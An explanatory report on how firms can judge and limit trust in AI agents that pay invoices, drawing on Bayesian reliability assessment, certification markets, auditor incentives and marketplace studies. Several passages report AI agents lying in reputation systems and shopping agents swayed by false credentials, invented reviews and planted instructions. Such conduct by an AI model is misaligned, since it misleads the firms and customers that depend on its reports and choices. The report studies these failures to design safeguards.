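The firm needs someone to justify using a higher figure. The operator has an interest in claiming 95%, and the model's provider knows what it changed but not how the change affects the agent's work on invoices. An issuer that has tested many agents before and after updates is better placed to justify a figure. If it found that 40 of 50 similar updates left reliability unchanged, the true share would plausibly lie between 67% and 89%. Even that evidence would require a lot of testing, because it takes several hundred tasks to tell whether one update made an agent unreliable.

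The firm can avoid most of this argument by running the 400 old invoices through the new version with the bank disconnected. If the new version makes no serious error, and nobody has tuned it on those invoices, the belief rises from 90% to 99.7%, or from 50% to 97%.

### Reputational laundering

An operator can also exploit a firm's willingness to carry evidence over. It can build a good record with one agent and then use that record to sell the services of a worse one. This is known as reputational laundering.

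An operator can profit from an agent's good track record by selling the identity that earned it. RNWY's *Can AI Agents Fake Identity?* (2026) warns that a proposed token standard, ERC-7857, lets owners sell an agent together with its training data. RNWY publishes trust scores for agents, so it has a commercial interest in the warning. An operator can also profit without selling the identity, by earning the record with an expensive model, then switching to a cheaper one and keeping the savings.

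A switch to a worse model is hardest to detect when the agent has a long record. Suppose the invoice agent has its certificate and a record of 10,000 payments with ten serious errors, and the operator then switches to a model with the unreliable agent's error rate. If the firm keeps adding new payments to the old tally, its belief that the agent is reliable will take about 5,000 more payments to fall to 50%, and the agent will have made about 50 more serious errors by then. If the firm had learned of the switch and cut its belief to 90%, the belief would on average fall to 50% after about 160 payments and one or two serious errors.

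The operator's log should therefore record the digest of the configuration manifest with every payment, so that readers can count each version's results separately. Where a firm cannot verify the digest, it can let old evidence lose weight with time. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) does this for skills, which are add-on packages for agents. A skill's trust score falls according to

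$$T(t) = T_0\, e^{-\lambda (t - t_{\text{last}})},$$

where $t_{\text{last}}$ is the date of the last update. With the paper's default $\lambda$ of 0.01 per day, the score halves about every 69 days. An update ends the decline, and the system calculates a new score from current data.

This makes sense for packages, which become dangerous when nobody maintains them, but not for the invoice agent. An update makes the agent's old record doubtful, so it should lower the firm's belief. If a firm has no useful evidence about an agent, its belief should return to the market average of 50%, not to zero. At the rate of suspected model changes that Chauvin and colleagues measured, the chance of at least one in 90 days is 19%. If each change is like replacing the agent with a random one from the market, a belief of 99.9% should fall to about 90% after 90 days in which the firm learns nothing new.

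### The least favourable starting belief

A real firm knows much less than the firm in the invented market, which deals with only two kinds of agent and knows how common each is. Engineers who assess safety-critical software, such as the systems that shut down nuclear reactors, have the same problem, and some use a method called conservative Bayesian inference.

The method grew out of work such as *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, by Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, which starts from the observation that nobody can be certain of a claim about reliability. An assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports and then, of all the starting distributions that fit those beliefs, uses the one that gives the worst prediction.

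Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, give the basic theorem. Suppose the assessor has confidence $1-\alpha$ that the error rate is at most *y*, and the software then completes *n* independent tasks without an error. Its expected error rate is at most

$$\frac{y(1-y)^n(1-\alpha) + z(1-z)^n\alpha}{(1-y)^n(1-\alpha) + (1-z)^n\alpha},$$

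where *z* is whichever error rate above *y* makes the whole expression largest.

The formula describes a worst-case market with two kinds of agent. Good agents barely meet the standard the assessor claimed. Bad agents have an error rate of *z*, which is low enough to give them a fair chance of surviving *n* tasks but high enough to do harm afterwards.

Suppose the firm is 94% confident that the invoice agent's error rate is at most 0.1%. Before any real work, the bound is 6.1%, because the remaining 6% could belong to an agent that gets every payment wrong. After 500 clean payments, the worst value of *z* is about 0.3%, and the bound is

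$$\frac{0.001 \times 0.999^{500} \times 0.94 + 0.003 \times 0.997^{500} \times 0.06}{0.999^{500} \times 0.94 + 0.997^{500} \times 0.06} \approx 0.00105,$$

or about 0.105%. The next table shows how the bound depends on the firm's initial confidence.

| Initial confidence in an error rate of at most 0.1% | Bound before any payments | After 100 clean payments | After 500 clean payments |
|---|---|---|---|
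| 10% | 90% | 1.2% | 0.32% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.38% | 0.16% |
| 94% | 6.1% | 0.12% | 0.105% |

If the firm starts with no confidence, the theorem gives no useful bound, however long the clean record, because there is always some distribution under which a terrible agent has been lucky. A record therefore needs some outside assurance, which a certificate can supply.

The 94% may be unreliable because it assumes that every agent has an error rate of either 0.1% or 1%. In a real market some agents will have a rate of 0.3%, and 300 clean test tasks are only about 1.8 times as probable for an agent at 0.1% as for one at 0.3%. A cautious assessor might claim only 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. The bound after 500 clean payments would then be about 1%, ten times the earlier bound. To get a lower bound, the firm needs a longer test or another reason to believe the rate is low, such as control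 software that blocks payments to unknown accounts.

Zhao, Robu and colleagues apply the method to self-driving cars for a similar reason. Showing a very low accident rate by road testing alone would take an infeasible number of miles, so they look for prior knowledge that can shorten the road tests.

#### What one failure does

*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) shows that if the assessor has stated only one confidence level, a single failure reduces the guaranteed probability of future success to zero, and no number of successes can raise it again. This happens because the assessor's statement allows for a market in which good software never fails and bad software nearly always does, so a failure there proves that the software is bad. To avoid this, the assessor needs evidence that the software is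 very reliable but not perfect. A firm could easily defend that belief about a language-model agent.

Salako and Muhammad cite earlier work by Bev Littlewood and David Wright, which found that after a programmer fixes the fault behind a failure, it is more cautious to keep the failure in the record and assume that the fix changed nothing than to discard the record and start again. Suppose the assessor wants to be 99% sure that the next 46 tasks will succeed. If the assessor starts by treating all error rates as equally likely, this takes 4,602 tasks without a failure, or 9,229 tasks in total if one fails. Under one of Salako and Muhammad's conservative starting beliefs, the numbers are 46,861 and 52,320.

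One copy of the invoice agent would need more than four years to pay 46,861 invoices, while a thousand copies would need less than two days. But the copies share their mistakes, so their payments are far from independent. Salako and Muhammad warn that even small departures from independence can matter a great deal. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) shows how an assessor can include doubts about independence in the calculation.

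#### Replacing software under the worst case

Littlewood and colleagues also study what happens when a new system replaces an old one whose error rate $p_A$ is known. If the assessor has confidence *c* that the new system is no worse, its expected error rate is at most

$$1 - (1-p_A)\,c.$$

If the old system failed 0.1% of the time and the assessor is 80% confident that the new one is no worse, the upper bound on the new system's chance of failure is about 20%, because a worse system might fail every time. Even if the assessor is certain that the new system is no worse, the bound is still 0.1%, because it doesn't account for a possible improvement.

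With these numbers, the basic theorem lowers the bound from 20% to about 0.18% after the new system makes 100 clean payments. At the same point, the calculation with two kinds of agent gave a belief of 96%, or an expected error rate of 0.14%. The two methods' results therefore differ greatly on the day of an update but only slightly a few days later. A firm can avoid choosing between them by limiting what the agent may do for its first hundred payments after an update. According to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026), later work on self-driving cars has taken the approach further, using safe driving before a software change to support safety claims when there is little driving after it.

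### When a certificate still adds something

If the test and the real work reveal the same weaknesses, a certificate becomes less valuable as the record grows.

| Clean real payments | Belief without the certificate | Belief with it | Fewer serious errors expected per 1,000 invoices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 94% | 3.9 |
| 100 | 71% | 97% | 2.4 |
| 500 | 98.9% | 99.9% | 0.1 |

After 500 clean payments, the firm should not pay much for another 300 ordinary test tasks, but it might still pay for a test of hostile emails. An agent can go a year without meeting a skilled fraudster, so its record may contain no evidence about such attacks, while a laboratory can produce a hundred in an afternoon. But real work includes odd invoices that no testers thought of, and it shows how the operator treats its customers once it has their money.

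Studies of human markets also suggest that certificates matter most to sellers with little other evidence of their quality. In *Market Structure, Reputation, and the Value of Quality Certification* (2015), Elfenbein, Fisman and McManus compared near-identical listings on eBay's British site from sellers with and without the "top rated seller" badge. The badge increased demand most for sellers with short records, in crowded markets, and in categories where few other sellers had it.

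Hui, Saeedi, Spagnolo and Tadelis (2018), in *Certification, Reputation and Entry*, studied what happened when eBay made its seller badge harder to earn. They compared hundreds of product categories, some affected much more than others. More new sellers entered the categories where the badge had become hardest to get. These newcomers were better on average but varied more in quality, with more at both extremes. A plausible reason is that newcomers without a badge now faced fewer rivals who had one, and the best newcomers could hope to earn a badge that meant more.

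Licences for home services had less influence. Farronato, Fradkin, Larsen and Brynjolfsson (2020), in *Consumer Protection in an Online World*, estimated the effect of displaying a verified licence from differences in when a platform began to display it for each professional. Customers cared much less about licences than about reviews and prices. States and occupations with stricter licensing rules had less competition and higher prices, but customers were no more satisfied.

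These results do not apply directly to agents. eBay awards its badge for past sales, so the badge summarises a track record rather than adding separate evidence, as a laboratory test would. A licence is more like a certificate, but the licensing study measured customers' choices and satisfaction, which can miss problems that appear later. A customer can give five stars to an electrician whose wiring starts a fire three years later, and a firm can praise an invoice agent before a supplier reports a missing payment. Customers may therefore ignore a licence that would have protected them. A firm that selects agents with software could instead weight a certificate according to its likelihood ratio.

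The bigger difference is that an agent's identity is less stable than an eBay seller's. Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026), in *Dissociative Identity*, argue that language-model agents lack the grounding that reputation mechanisms need. This is a serious objection to relying on an agent's record alone, but it is weaker if the record belongs to an identifiable company and each entry names the agent version that did the work.

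### A way in for newcomers

Suppose firms hire an invoice agent only if they are at least 90% sure that it is reliable. A newcomer without a certificate would need 243 clean payments to reach that level, but no firm will hire it to make them. With the certificate, it starts at 94%, so it can be hired and begin to build a record. Reliable newcomers that fail the test through bad luck still have to wait to be hired.

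With a certificate, the operator can also steal more money before it has much to lose. In the earlier example without a stake, honesty was more profitable than theft at €30,000 of payments a month but less profitable at €100,000. If a certificate lets a new agent start at €100,000 a month, theft is more profitable from the first month.

The problem is worse if a thief can get another certificate under a new name. In *Tempting the Agent*, an operator with a new identity has to rebuild its business from the start, but a new certificate could bring that business back at once. Suppose the tests cost €6,800 and starting again costs another €5,000. The operator steals €70,000, pays €11,800, and regains business worth €54,000, for a total of about €112,000, compared with €60,000 for staying honest.

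Customers made newcomers wait to stop thieves from returning under new names, so a certificate that removes the wait also removes this protection. The issuer can restore it by certifying only operators it can identify and refusing those that have stolen before. Even then, theft is profitable in this example at a limit of €100,000 a month, so the firms should also require a stake or start with a lower limit.

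### A certified agent that starts to fail

Suppose the agent has its certificate and 500 clean payments, and then makes three serious errors in the next 50. Under the simple rule, each error divides the odds by ten, so the firm should still be about 68% sure that the agent is reliable. Most people who had just lost three payments would rightly be less confident than that.

The simple rule considers only two explanations, and neither fits three errors in 50 payments. An agent with an error rate of 0.1% would make exactly three errors in about 2 of every 100,000 such runs, and an agent with a rate of 1% would do so in about 1 of every 80. If the firm had allowed a 1% chance that something would break after task 500 and raise the agent's error rate to 5%, that explanation would have a probability of about 99% after the three errors.

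Even if the certificate and the record of 500 payments are both accurate, the agent may have changed since then. The firm should stop the payments first, then check whether the configuration has changed. If it has not, the firm should examine the three invoices. A single new kind of forgery may have caused all three errors, in which case the agent is probably as good as before on everything else.

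AI agents seem to react to late failures in a similar way. *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) describes games in which language-model agents decided how much of a limited budget to spend on checking their teammates. They checked a teammate less as it proved reliable, then more again when it later failed.

A reputation system also needs a rule for how much good work can make up for a failure. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) analyses agents that submit reports, some of them false. An agent starts with a score of 2/3, and a single false report reduces it to 1/2. If true and false reports count equally, an agent that lies in a quarter of its reports will eventually have a score of 3/4, higher than when it started. A larger fixed penalty reduces how often an agent can lie and keep a good score, but still allows some lying. Only penalties that grow with each false report will eventually ruin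 the score of any agent that keeps lying at a steady rate.

Growing penalties suit deliberate misconduct better than mistakes. Even a reliable invoice agent will make about ten serious errors in 10,000 payments, and these penalties would drive down its score too. A firm should reserve them for proven theft and account for ordinary errors with the likelihood ratios.

The evidence can also conflict when an agent with a good record fails a test. Failing the 300-task test has a ratio of about 0.27, so an agent that fails it but has 500 clean payments is still about 96% likely to be reliable. But if the test covered hostile emails and none of the 500 payments involved them, the firm should trust the test.

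### From belief to a spending limit

A firm can trust an agent up to a limit and raise that limit as evidence accumulates. Suppose the firm accepts an expected loss of €5 per invoice, and a serious error loses the full amount of the invoice. The largest invoice the agent may pay is then €5 divided by its expected rate of serious errors.

| Evidence | Expected error rate | Largest invoice |
|---|---|---|
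| None | 0.55% | €900 |
| Certificate | 0.16% | €3,200 |
| Certificate and 500 clean payments | 0.10% | €5,000 |
| The same, just after a model update | 0.19% | €2,600 |

The last row uses the 80% chance that reliability did not change. The limit cannot exceed €5,000, however long the record, because even a reliable agent makes a serious error in 0.1% of its payments. The limit also does not stop an operator from stealing many small payments at once, so the firm needs a separate limit on the total.

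Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, propose the same kind of gradual expansion for new types of system. The owner starts on a small scale, which keeps the risk of accidents acceptable, and uses the evidence of safe operation to justify each increase.

The firm has to put the limits where the agent cannot override them. Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, recommends building spending caps, lists of approved recipients and time limits into the agent's wallet, so that they hold even if the software directing the agent misbehaves. People or other software can handle questions that need judgment, such as whether a permitted supplier is also a suitable one. After each payment, the audit evidence is used to adjust the agent's permissions and limits. The chapter is conceptual and gives no rule for how fast the limits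 should rise.

Limits that stay too low also create extra work, because somebody has to approve every larger payment. In the games in *Trust Between AI Agents*, the agent that never came to trust its teammates lost every difficult scenario, nearly always because of a penalty for indecision. That penalty was a design choice, so the result is little evidence of how much checking an invoice firm should do, but it does show that maximum checking is not automatically the safest policy.

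### AgentValve

In *AgentValve*, Zhang, Luo and Kate (2026) present a protocol that sets payment limits in open markets, where anyone can register an agent. They report that more than 550,000 agent identities had registered in blockchain-based markets by October 2026.

AgentValve does not calculate a public score. It keeps a network of links, each of which states how much money one participant trusts another with. A client can pay a provider only if a chain of links with enough unused capacity connects them. Suppose the firm trusts its accountant with €5,000, and the accountant trusts the invoice agent with €2,000. The firm can then pay the agent up to €2,000 for its services. If it pays €500, the protocol reserves €500 on both links, so that no other payment can rely on the same trust. The firm's feedback determines what happens next:

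- After positive feedback, both links get their €500 back, and the firm gains a new direct link to the agent worth €500.
- After neutral feedback, or none before a deadline, both links get their €500 back and no new link appears.
- After negative feedback, both links permanently lose €500.

A thief may create thousands of fake (Sybil) identities that trust and praise each other, but honest clients can reach them only through links from honest participants. At any moment, the honest participants together can therefore lose no more than the total capacity of those links. Zhang and colleagues tested this with up to 10,000 fake identities. Under two comparison policies, which added up positive feedback from everyone, 10,000 identities could take 10,000 times as much as one, but under AgentValve the limit on losses stayed the same.

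A newcomer has no links, so AgentValve begins with a set of participants that everyone assumes to be honest. A new provider pays one of them a non-refundable fee and receives a link worth the same amount. To accept €1,000 of payments at a time, it has to pay €1,000. A thief therefore gains nothing by using up the link, while an honest provider can use it again after each satisfied client. The protocol does not use test results. A trusted participant could perhaps offer certified newcomers a discount, but the fee would then no longer cover what a thief could take.

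The protocol also limits the damage from false complaints. A malicious client can destroy honest participants' links by paying for a service and then giving negative feedback, but it must first earn links into the honest part of the network by buying services from honest providers. If chains are limited to six links, the attacker can destroy at most €5 of capacity between honest participants for each euro it pays to honest providers.

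These protections block some payments. Zhang and colleagues built a network of 1,055 participants from Ethereum transfers made between January and August 2026, and tried 100 payments. The network could not carry 44 of them by any route. The strictest route limits allowed 13 payments and the loosest allowed 50. In larger and denser simulated networks, nearly all payments succeeded when the rules allowed two or more routes of up to ten links. Past transfers are only a rough substitute for trust, but a young market would probably turn away many honest clients. Each payment over a direct link would cost about $0.04 to $0.21.

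AgentValve fits the invoice firm less well for two reasons. First, it limits what a client pays a provider, but the firm's larger risk is the money the agent sends to suppliers. The firm would have to apply the same accounting to those payments. Second, errors may surface too late. If suppliers take 60 days to complain and the deadline for feedback is 30 days, the links recover before anyone knows that a payment went wrong. Extending the deadline would tie up honest participants' capacity for longer.

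The limits can also rise much faster than the evidence justifies. If the firm has a direct link of €100, uses all of it and gives positive feedback, the link grows to €200. After ten such payments, each using the full link, it reaches €102,400. Yet ten clean payments raise the firm's belief that the agent is reliable only from 50% to 52%, and a patient thief could easily make them. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that positive feedback increases what clients can lose, and that their guarantee covers the possible loss at one moment, not the total over time. The firm could keep the reservations and the protection against fake identities, but set its own ceiling on each link and raise it only as its estimate of the agent's error rate falls.

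## Relying too much on certificates

A firm relies too much on a certificate if it gives the certificate more weight than the evidence supports or drops another check that was still worth doing. Either mistake can leave the firm worse off than if it had never seen a certificate.

Suppose a clerk at the invoice firm checks every payment before it goes out and stops 80% of the serious errors. The certificate is from the 300-task test and has a likelihood ratio of about 15.

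| | Serious errors per 1,000 invoices that get past the firm |
|---|---|
| Uncertified agent, no clerk | 5.5 |
| Uncertified agent and clerk | 1.1 |
| Certified agent, no clerk | 1.6 |
| Certified agent and clerk | 0.3 |

If the firm hires a certified agent and stops the clerk's checks, more errors will get through than when the clerk checked an uncertified agent.

Dropping the check can still be sensible. If the average invoice is for €1,000, the clerk saves the firm about €4.40 per invoice with an uncertified agent but only €1.25 with a certified one, so a check that costs €2 per invoice is no longer worth keeping. But if the laboratory had built its test from near-identical versions of 30 invoices, so that the true ratio was 1.3, the clerk would still save €3.90 per invoice. The firm would then have given up a check worth almost twice its cost because it overrated the certificate.

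### Bad applicants and the TRUSTe seal

Operators choose whether to apply for a certificate, and those with the worst agents may want one most. Suppose half of the operators with unreliable agents apply, but only a tenth of those with reliable agents do, because they can win customers in other ways. If a lax issuer passes every reliable applicant and 90% of the unreliable ones, the likelihood ratio of its certificate is 0.10 divided by 0.45, or about 0.22. The certificate should then lower the firm's belief that the agent is reliable from 50% to 18%. With the same applicants, a pass on the 300-task test would have a ratio of about 3 and raise the belief to 75%. A strict test therefore remains useful when operators with unreliable agents are more likely to apply, though much less useful than when both groups apply at the same rate.

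This seems to have happened to a well-known certificate for websites. In the 2000s, sites paid TRUSTe up to $7,999 a year to display its privacy seal. In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, Edelman (2009) compared TRUSTe's members with other sites among roughly half a million of the most visited. He judged which sites deserved trust using automated tests by SiteAdvisor, a company whose advisory board he sat on. SiteAdvisor's software gave each web form a new email address and counted the junk mail that followed. It also downloaded every program it found, installed each on a separate virtual computer, and looked for spyware.

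Of the 924 sites with the seal, 50 (5.4%) failed the tests, compared with 2.5% of the sites without it. In the terms of the invoice example, the seal had a likelihood ratio of about 0.45, so a visitor who saw it should have trusted the site slightly less. The difference shrank but remained when Edelman counted only sites with downloads or sign-up forms, which have more ways to fail.

TRUSTe relied mainly on what applicants said about themselves, and had reportedly revoked two certificates in ten years. It received 3,416 complaints after January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything. The share of members that were untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's later measurements rose from 0% (of 28 members) in January 1998 to 1.8% in January 2000 and 3.4% in January 2006. Edelman had no measurements from the earlier years, so he had to assume that sites had always behaved as they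 did when SiteAdvisor tested them.

TRUSTe replied that SiteAdvisor was a potentially useful monitoring tool but not an authority on privacy, and that two of the worst companies Edelman had named were no longer members. The objection about privacy is partly fair, because TRUSTe's rules did not limit how much email a site sent or forbid bundled advertising software. A site could keep every promise in its privacy policy and still send its users excessive mail. But few visitors would have known how little the seal covered, and Edelman's measure is closer to what they wanted to know. TRUSTe also wrote that an accreditation programme like its own would err on the side of calling companies trustworthy. Such an issuer passes more bad applicants, which lowers the value of every certificate it signs.

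Edelman found better results for a stricter competitor, BBBOnLine, but the evidence is weak. Only three of its 287 certified sites failed, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 3%. Among sites with forms or downloads, BBBOnLine's members looked worse than other sites, although this could easily be due to chance. It is safer to conclude that BBBOnLine avoided TRUSTe's problem than that its seal identified good sites.

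Edelman suggests that customers can keep trusting a worthless seal, and sites can keep paying for it, for a long time if some customers never learn that it is worthless and others judge it by the good companies that displayed it first. Microsoft and eBay, for example, both displayed TRUSTe's seal.

Another weakness is that a certifier may skip the reviews it promises. In November 2014, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of its promised yearly reviews between 2006 and January 2013. TRUSTe paid $200,000 and settled without admitting wrongdoing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014). Its chief executive said the companies had multi-year contracts and that TRUSTe had reviewed the vast majority of them every other year. PNRC's *FTC Penalizes TRUSTe* (2014) reports the company's statement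 that it missed less than 10% of the reviews due. The settlement, which the FTC (2015) made final the following March, forbids TRUSTe from misrepresenting how it certifies companies.

A missed review probably matters more for an agent than for a privacy policy. At the rate of suspected model changes that Chauvin and colleagues measured, the chance of at least one change is 58% over one year and 82% over two. The firm should therefore ask for the date of the last completed test as well as the certificate's expiry date.

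### Who pays the issuer

TRUSTe charged the websites it assessed. Auditors and credit rating agencies usually charge the clients they assess too, and a client that dislikes an honest report can hire someone more lenient next time. An experiment in Gujarat, India, shows how much this arrangement can distort reports and how much a different one can correct them.

Gujarat requires its most polluting factories to submit yearly audits of their emissions. Each factory ordinarily chooses and pays its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's regulator to change this for a random half of 473 factories over two years:

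1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the real cost of an audit.
3. Independent engineers returned unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings best matched the engineers' earned more.

Under the ordinary system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit, often placing them just below it. Under the new system, these false reports fell by about 80%. Nine firms worked under both systems in the first year and 15 in the second. They reported more pollution under the new system, so the improvement did not come simply from choosing more honest auditors.

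The factories responded by cutting average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the drop came from the dirtiest factories, which faced the harshest penalties. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could have been chance. The drop in average pollution also depends heavily on a few factories with extreme readings, and capping the top 1% of readings roughly halves it. Duflo and colleagues argue that the extreme readings were real, because these factories had long records of violations.

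The researchers introduced all the changes together, so they could not measure how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, which is some evidence that paying for accuracy helped. Random assignment may have been essential, because without it a factory could still have chosen an auditor known for leniency.

Suppose the invoice agent's operator pays the laboratory, and the laboratory turns 30% of failed tests into passes. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of about 2.4 and raises the firm's belief to 71% instead of 94%. If better incentives reduced the false passes by 80%, the ratio would be about 7 and the belief 88%. The incentive is the same in software testing as in pollution audits, though the audits may be a poor guide to the size of the problem.

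A low price can be a sign of incomplete testing. Factories under the ordinary system paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit that would typically have cost around 40,000 to carry out properly, which suggests that some auditors did not take all the readings. If a laboratory charges less for a certificate than it would cost to write and check 300 new tasks, the firm should ask how the laboratory tested the agent.

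Credit ratings provide weaker evidence of the same kind. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by companies probably had more business at stake.

### The allegations against Delve

A more recent dispute concerns software companies. Large customers often ask for a SOC 2 report before buying software. In this report, an independent auditor assesses how well the seller protects data. The start-up Delve sells a platform that helps companies prepare for such audits.

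In *Delve* (March 2026), an anonymous writer called DeepDelver accused the start-up Delve of selling fraudulent compliance. The writer worked for one of Delve's clients and had learned that a publicly accessible spreadsheet exposed clients' audit reports. According to IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), the reports allegedly contained conclusions before the period under audit had ended, and rated safeguards as effective without evidence that anyone had reviewed who had access to systems or tested the response to an incident. *The Delve Scandal*, a blog post by the compliance vendor Captain Compliance, puts the number of leaked SOC 2 reports at 494 and claims that 493 used identical templates. It also reports that Delve left the start-up programme Y Combinator.

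Delve denies the claims. It says that it does not issue reports, that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions, and that the material its critics call pre-filled evidence consisted of standard templates.

The identical wording proves little, because honest auditors also use templates. A conclusion written before the evidence arrived would be much more serious, since an honest auditor would seldom write one. Even that might be innocent if the leaked files were drafts that the auditors later checked and changed. The allegations are unproven, so a firm that holds a report prepared through Delve should ask the auditor what it tested and when, instead of assuming the report is false.

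The dispute also shows how hard it can be to find out who is responsible for a certificate. A platform may collect the evidence, an auditor may sign the opinion, and the seller may display the badge. If each assumes that another has checked the facts, they may go unchecked. For an agent's certificate, the firm needs the name of the organisation that ran the tests and access to its records.

### When the buyer is an AI agent

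Firms may increasingly let their own agents choose which other agents to hire. A hiring agent could verify a digital signature in milliseconds and apply a likelihood ratio without being influenced by a logo. But the wording of an advertisement also affects language models, and some accept unchecked claims.

*Magentic Marketplace* (2025) describes a simulated market from Microsoft in which agents shopped for meals and building work for customers. Some businesses put false credentials in their descriptions, such as a Michelin Guide listing or a top health department rating. The researchers then counted the payments each business received.

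- Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected.
- GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also mostly resisted false credentials, although Gemini was somewhat vulnerable to planted instructions in the restaurant market.
- GPT-4o was vulnerable to several kinds of manipulation.
- GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, two small open models, were particularly easy to influence. False credentials and invented customer reviews both increased their payments to the businesses that used them.

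A model that ignores false credentials may not be good at judging credentials, because it might ignore genuine ones too. A buyer that treats every certificate as worthless also makes mistakes. A better test would give each model some certificates with valid signatures and some without, along with a way to check them.

The shopping agents also accepted the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and market. This could make certificates irrelevant, because a certified invoice agent would gain little if a faster, uncertified one had already won the contract.

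*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) found that a marketplace's own endorsement had a large effect on which products the tested models chose. The experiment used an imitation shopping site that showed eight products at a time, and randomly changed their positions, prices, ratings and badges, including the marketplace's "Overall Pick" endorsement. The table shows the estimated effects on a product that a model would otherwise choose 10% of the time.

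| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen with an "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Chosen with a "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Chosen with an average rating 0.1 higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Price increase that the badge would offset | 92% | 65% | 138% |

With Gemini as the buyer, a seller with the badge could more than double its price without losing sales. The researchers assigned the badges at random, so a badge contained no information about the product. But the models had no way to detect this, and on a real site an endorsement may well reflect good sales and few returns. The large differences between models are more troubling. The badge multiplied the odds of a sale by about 2.2 with GPT-4.1 and 6.7 with Gemini, so at least one of the two models almost certainly gave it the wrong weight.

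The models could also miss a small difference in track record. When one product had a rating 0.1 higher than otherwise identical products, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose it about 29% of the time and GPT-4.1 about 15%. An instruction to prioritise price reduced the badge's effect on the models' choices, so a firm can influence how its buyer chooses. The badges still affected choices when the models received a plain list of data instead of a web page.

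Newer research suggests that the problem remains, though it gives a more qualified picture. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), which covers seven models and 113,472 trials, measures the monetary value a shopping agent places on a seller's claim, such as an endorsement. This can reveal more than counting choices between equally priced products, where a bias can look like indifference. For example, if the order is random, an agent that always takes the first of two products will choose the endorsed one half the time, regardless of how it values endorsements.

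Wadi and Ma (2026), in *Does Rank Still Matter?*, conclude that the attributes a listing displays may matter more than its position when agents search. They found position effects on the final choice mainly when models used less reasoning effort, so a firm that lowers reasoning effort to save money may make the same model more biased by position. A certificate is one of the attributes a listing can display, so its influence could grow as position matters less.

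The firm can avoid much of this by having ordinary software, rather than the model, check the certificate. The software can check the signature, issuer, digest and expiry date, pass the model only a short verified statement, and delete any other claim of certification from the advertisement. The firm could also fix the weight of the certificate in advance, so that its buyer's trust in certificates does not change when the model does.

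### One threshold and many buyers

Even an accurate certificate can cause trouble if everybody uses it the same way. Suppose a large marketplace and a thousand firms all admit every agent that has passed the 300-task test, and no others. Operators will design their agents to pass that test and spend little on problems it doesn't cover. An agent that barely passes will get as much business as an excellent one. If the issuer revokes a popular agent's certificate, a thousand firms must stop paying invoices through it on the same afternoon.

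Agents from different operators can also share a weakness. The *2025 AI Agent Index* reports that nearly all of the prominent agents it covers depend on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families of models. A firm that replaces one certified agent with another may therefore still be using the same model.

Suppose 100 firms each use a certified agent from a different operator. Every month, each agent has a 1% chance of a failure that costs its firm €40,000. The average total loss is €40,000 a month whether or not the failures are independent, but the distribution of total losses is very different in the two cases.

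| | Months without any loss | A bad month |
|---|---|---|
| All failures independent | 37% | €200,000 or more, about once in 290 months |
| 80 agents fail together, 20 independently | 81% | €3.2 million or more, once in 100 months |
| All 100 agents fail together | 99% | €4 million, once in 100 months |

The market looks safest when the danger of a collective failure is greatest. If all the agents fail together, there is a 79% chance of two years without a loss. Someone judging the market by those two years could wrongly conclude that failures are very rare. Adding more firms would not make the record more informative, because they are all observing the same model.

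For a single firm, the chance of losing €40,000 this month is 1% in every row. But a shared failure is harder to recover from, because the replacement agents have failed too, the operators face hundreds of claims at once, and the insurer may run out of money. A firm can reduce this risk by staying able to pay urgent invoices by hand, or by using a second model from a different family to check large payments.

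Before 2008, financial regulators had built a similar threshold into law. From 1936, US regulators barred banks from buying bonds that the rating manuals classed as speculative. From 1975, the Securities and Exchange Commission used the ratings of agencies it recognised to decide how much capital securities firms must hold. A high rating was therefore valuable to a bond's seller even if buyers doubted the rating, because the rules let buyers hold a highly rated bond. The rules also led many institutions to rely on the same few agencies.

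The agencies gave their highest rating to thousands of securities backed by American mortgages. The official US inquiry into the financial crisis found that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave this rating in 2006 were later downgraded. The agencies had underestimated how many borrowers in different places could default at once. Treating the failures in the table as independent is the same mistake.

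In 2010, the Dodd-Frank Act required federal agencies to remove their reliance on credit ratings from their regulations and substitute other standards of creditworthiness. Banks could still consult a rating, but it was no longer enough to satisfy those rules. This can be difficult for a small bank, which may have nobody who can analyse a complicated bond, just as a small firm may have nobody who can test an agent. Reliance on ratings also continued outside the regulations, because many private contracts and investment policies still referred to them.

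For agents, a marketplace could publish test results and let each firm set its own requirements. Firms with different invoices and different tolerance for loss would then choose different agents. If the marketplace must set a minimum, it can at least combine it with the payment limits described earlier, so that an agent that passes the test starts with a small job instead of full access.

### Why certificates may still be worth having

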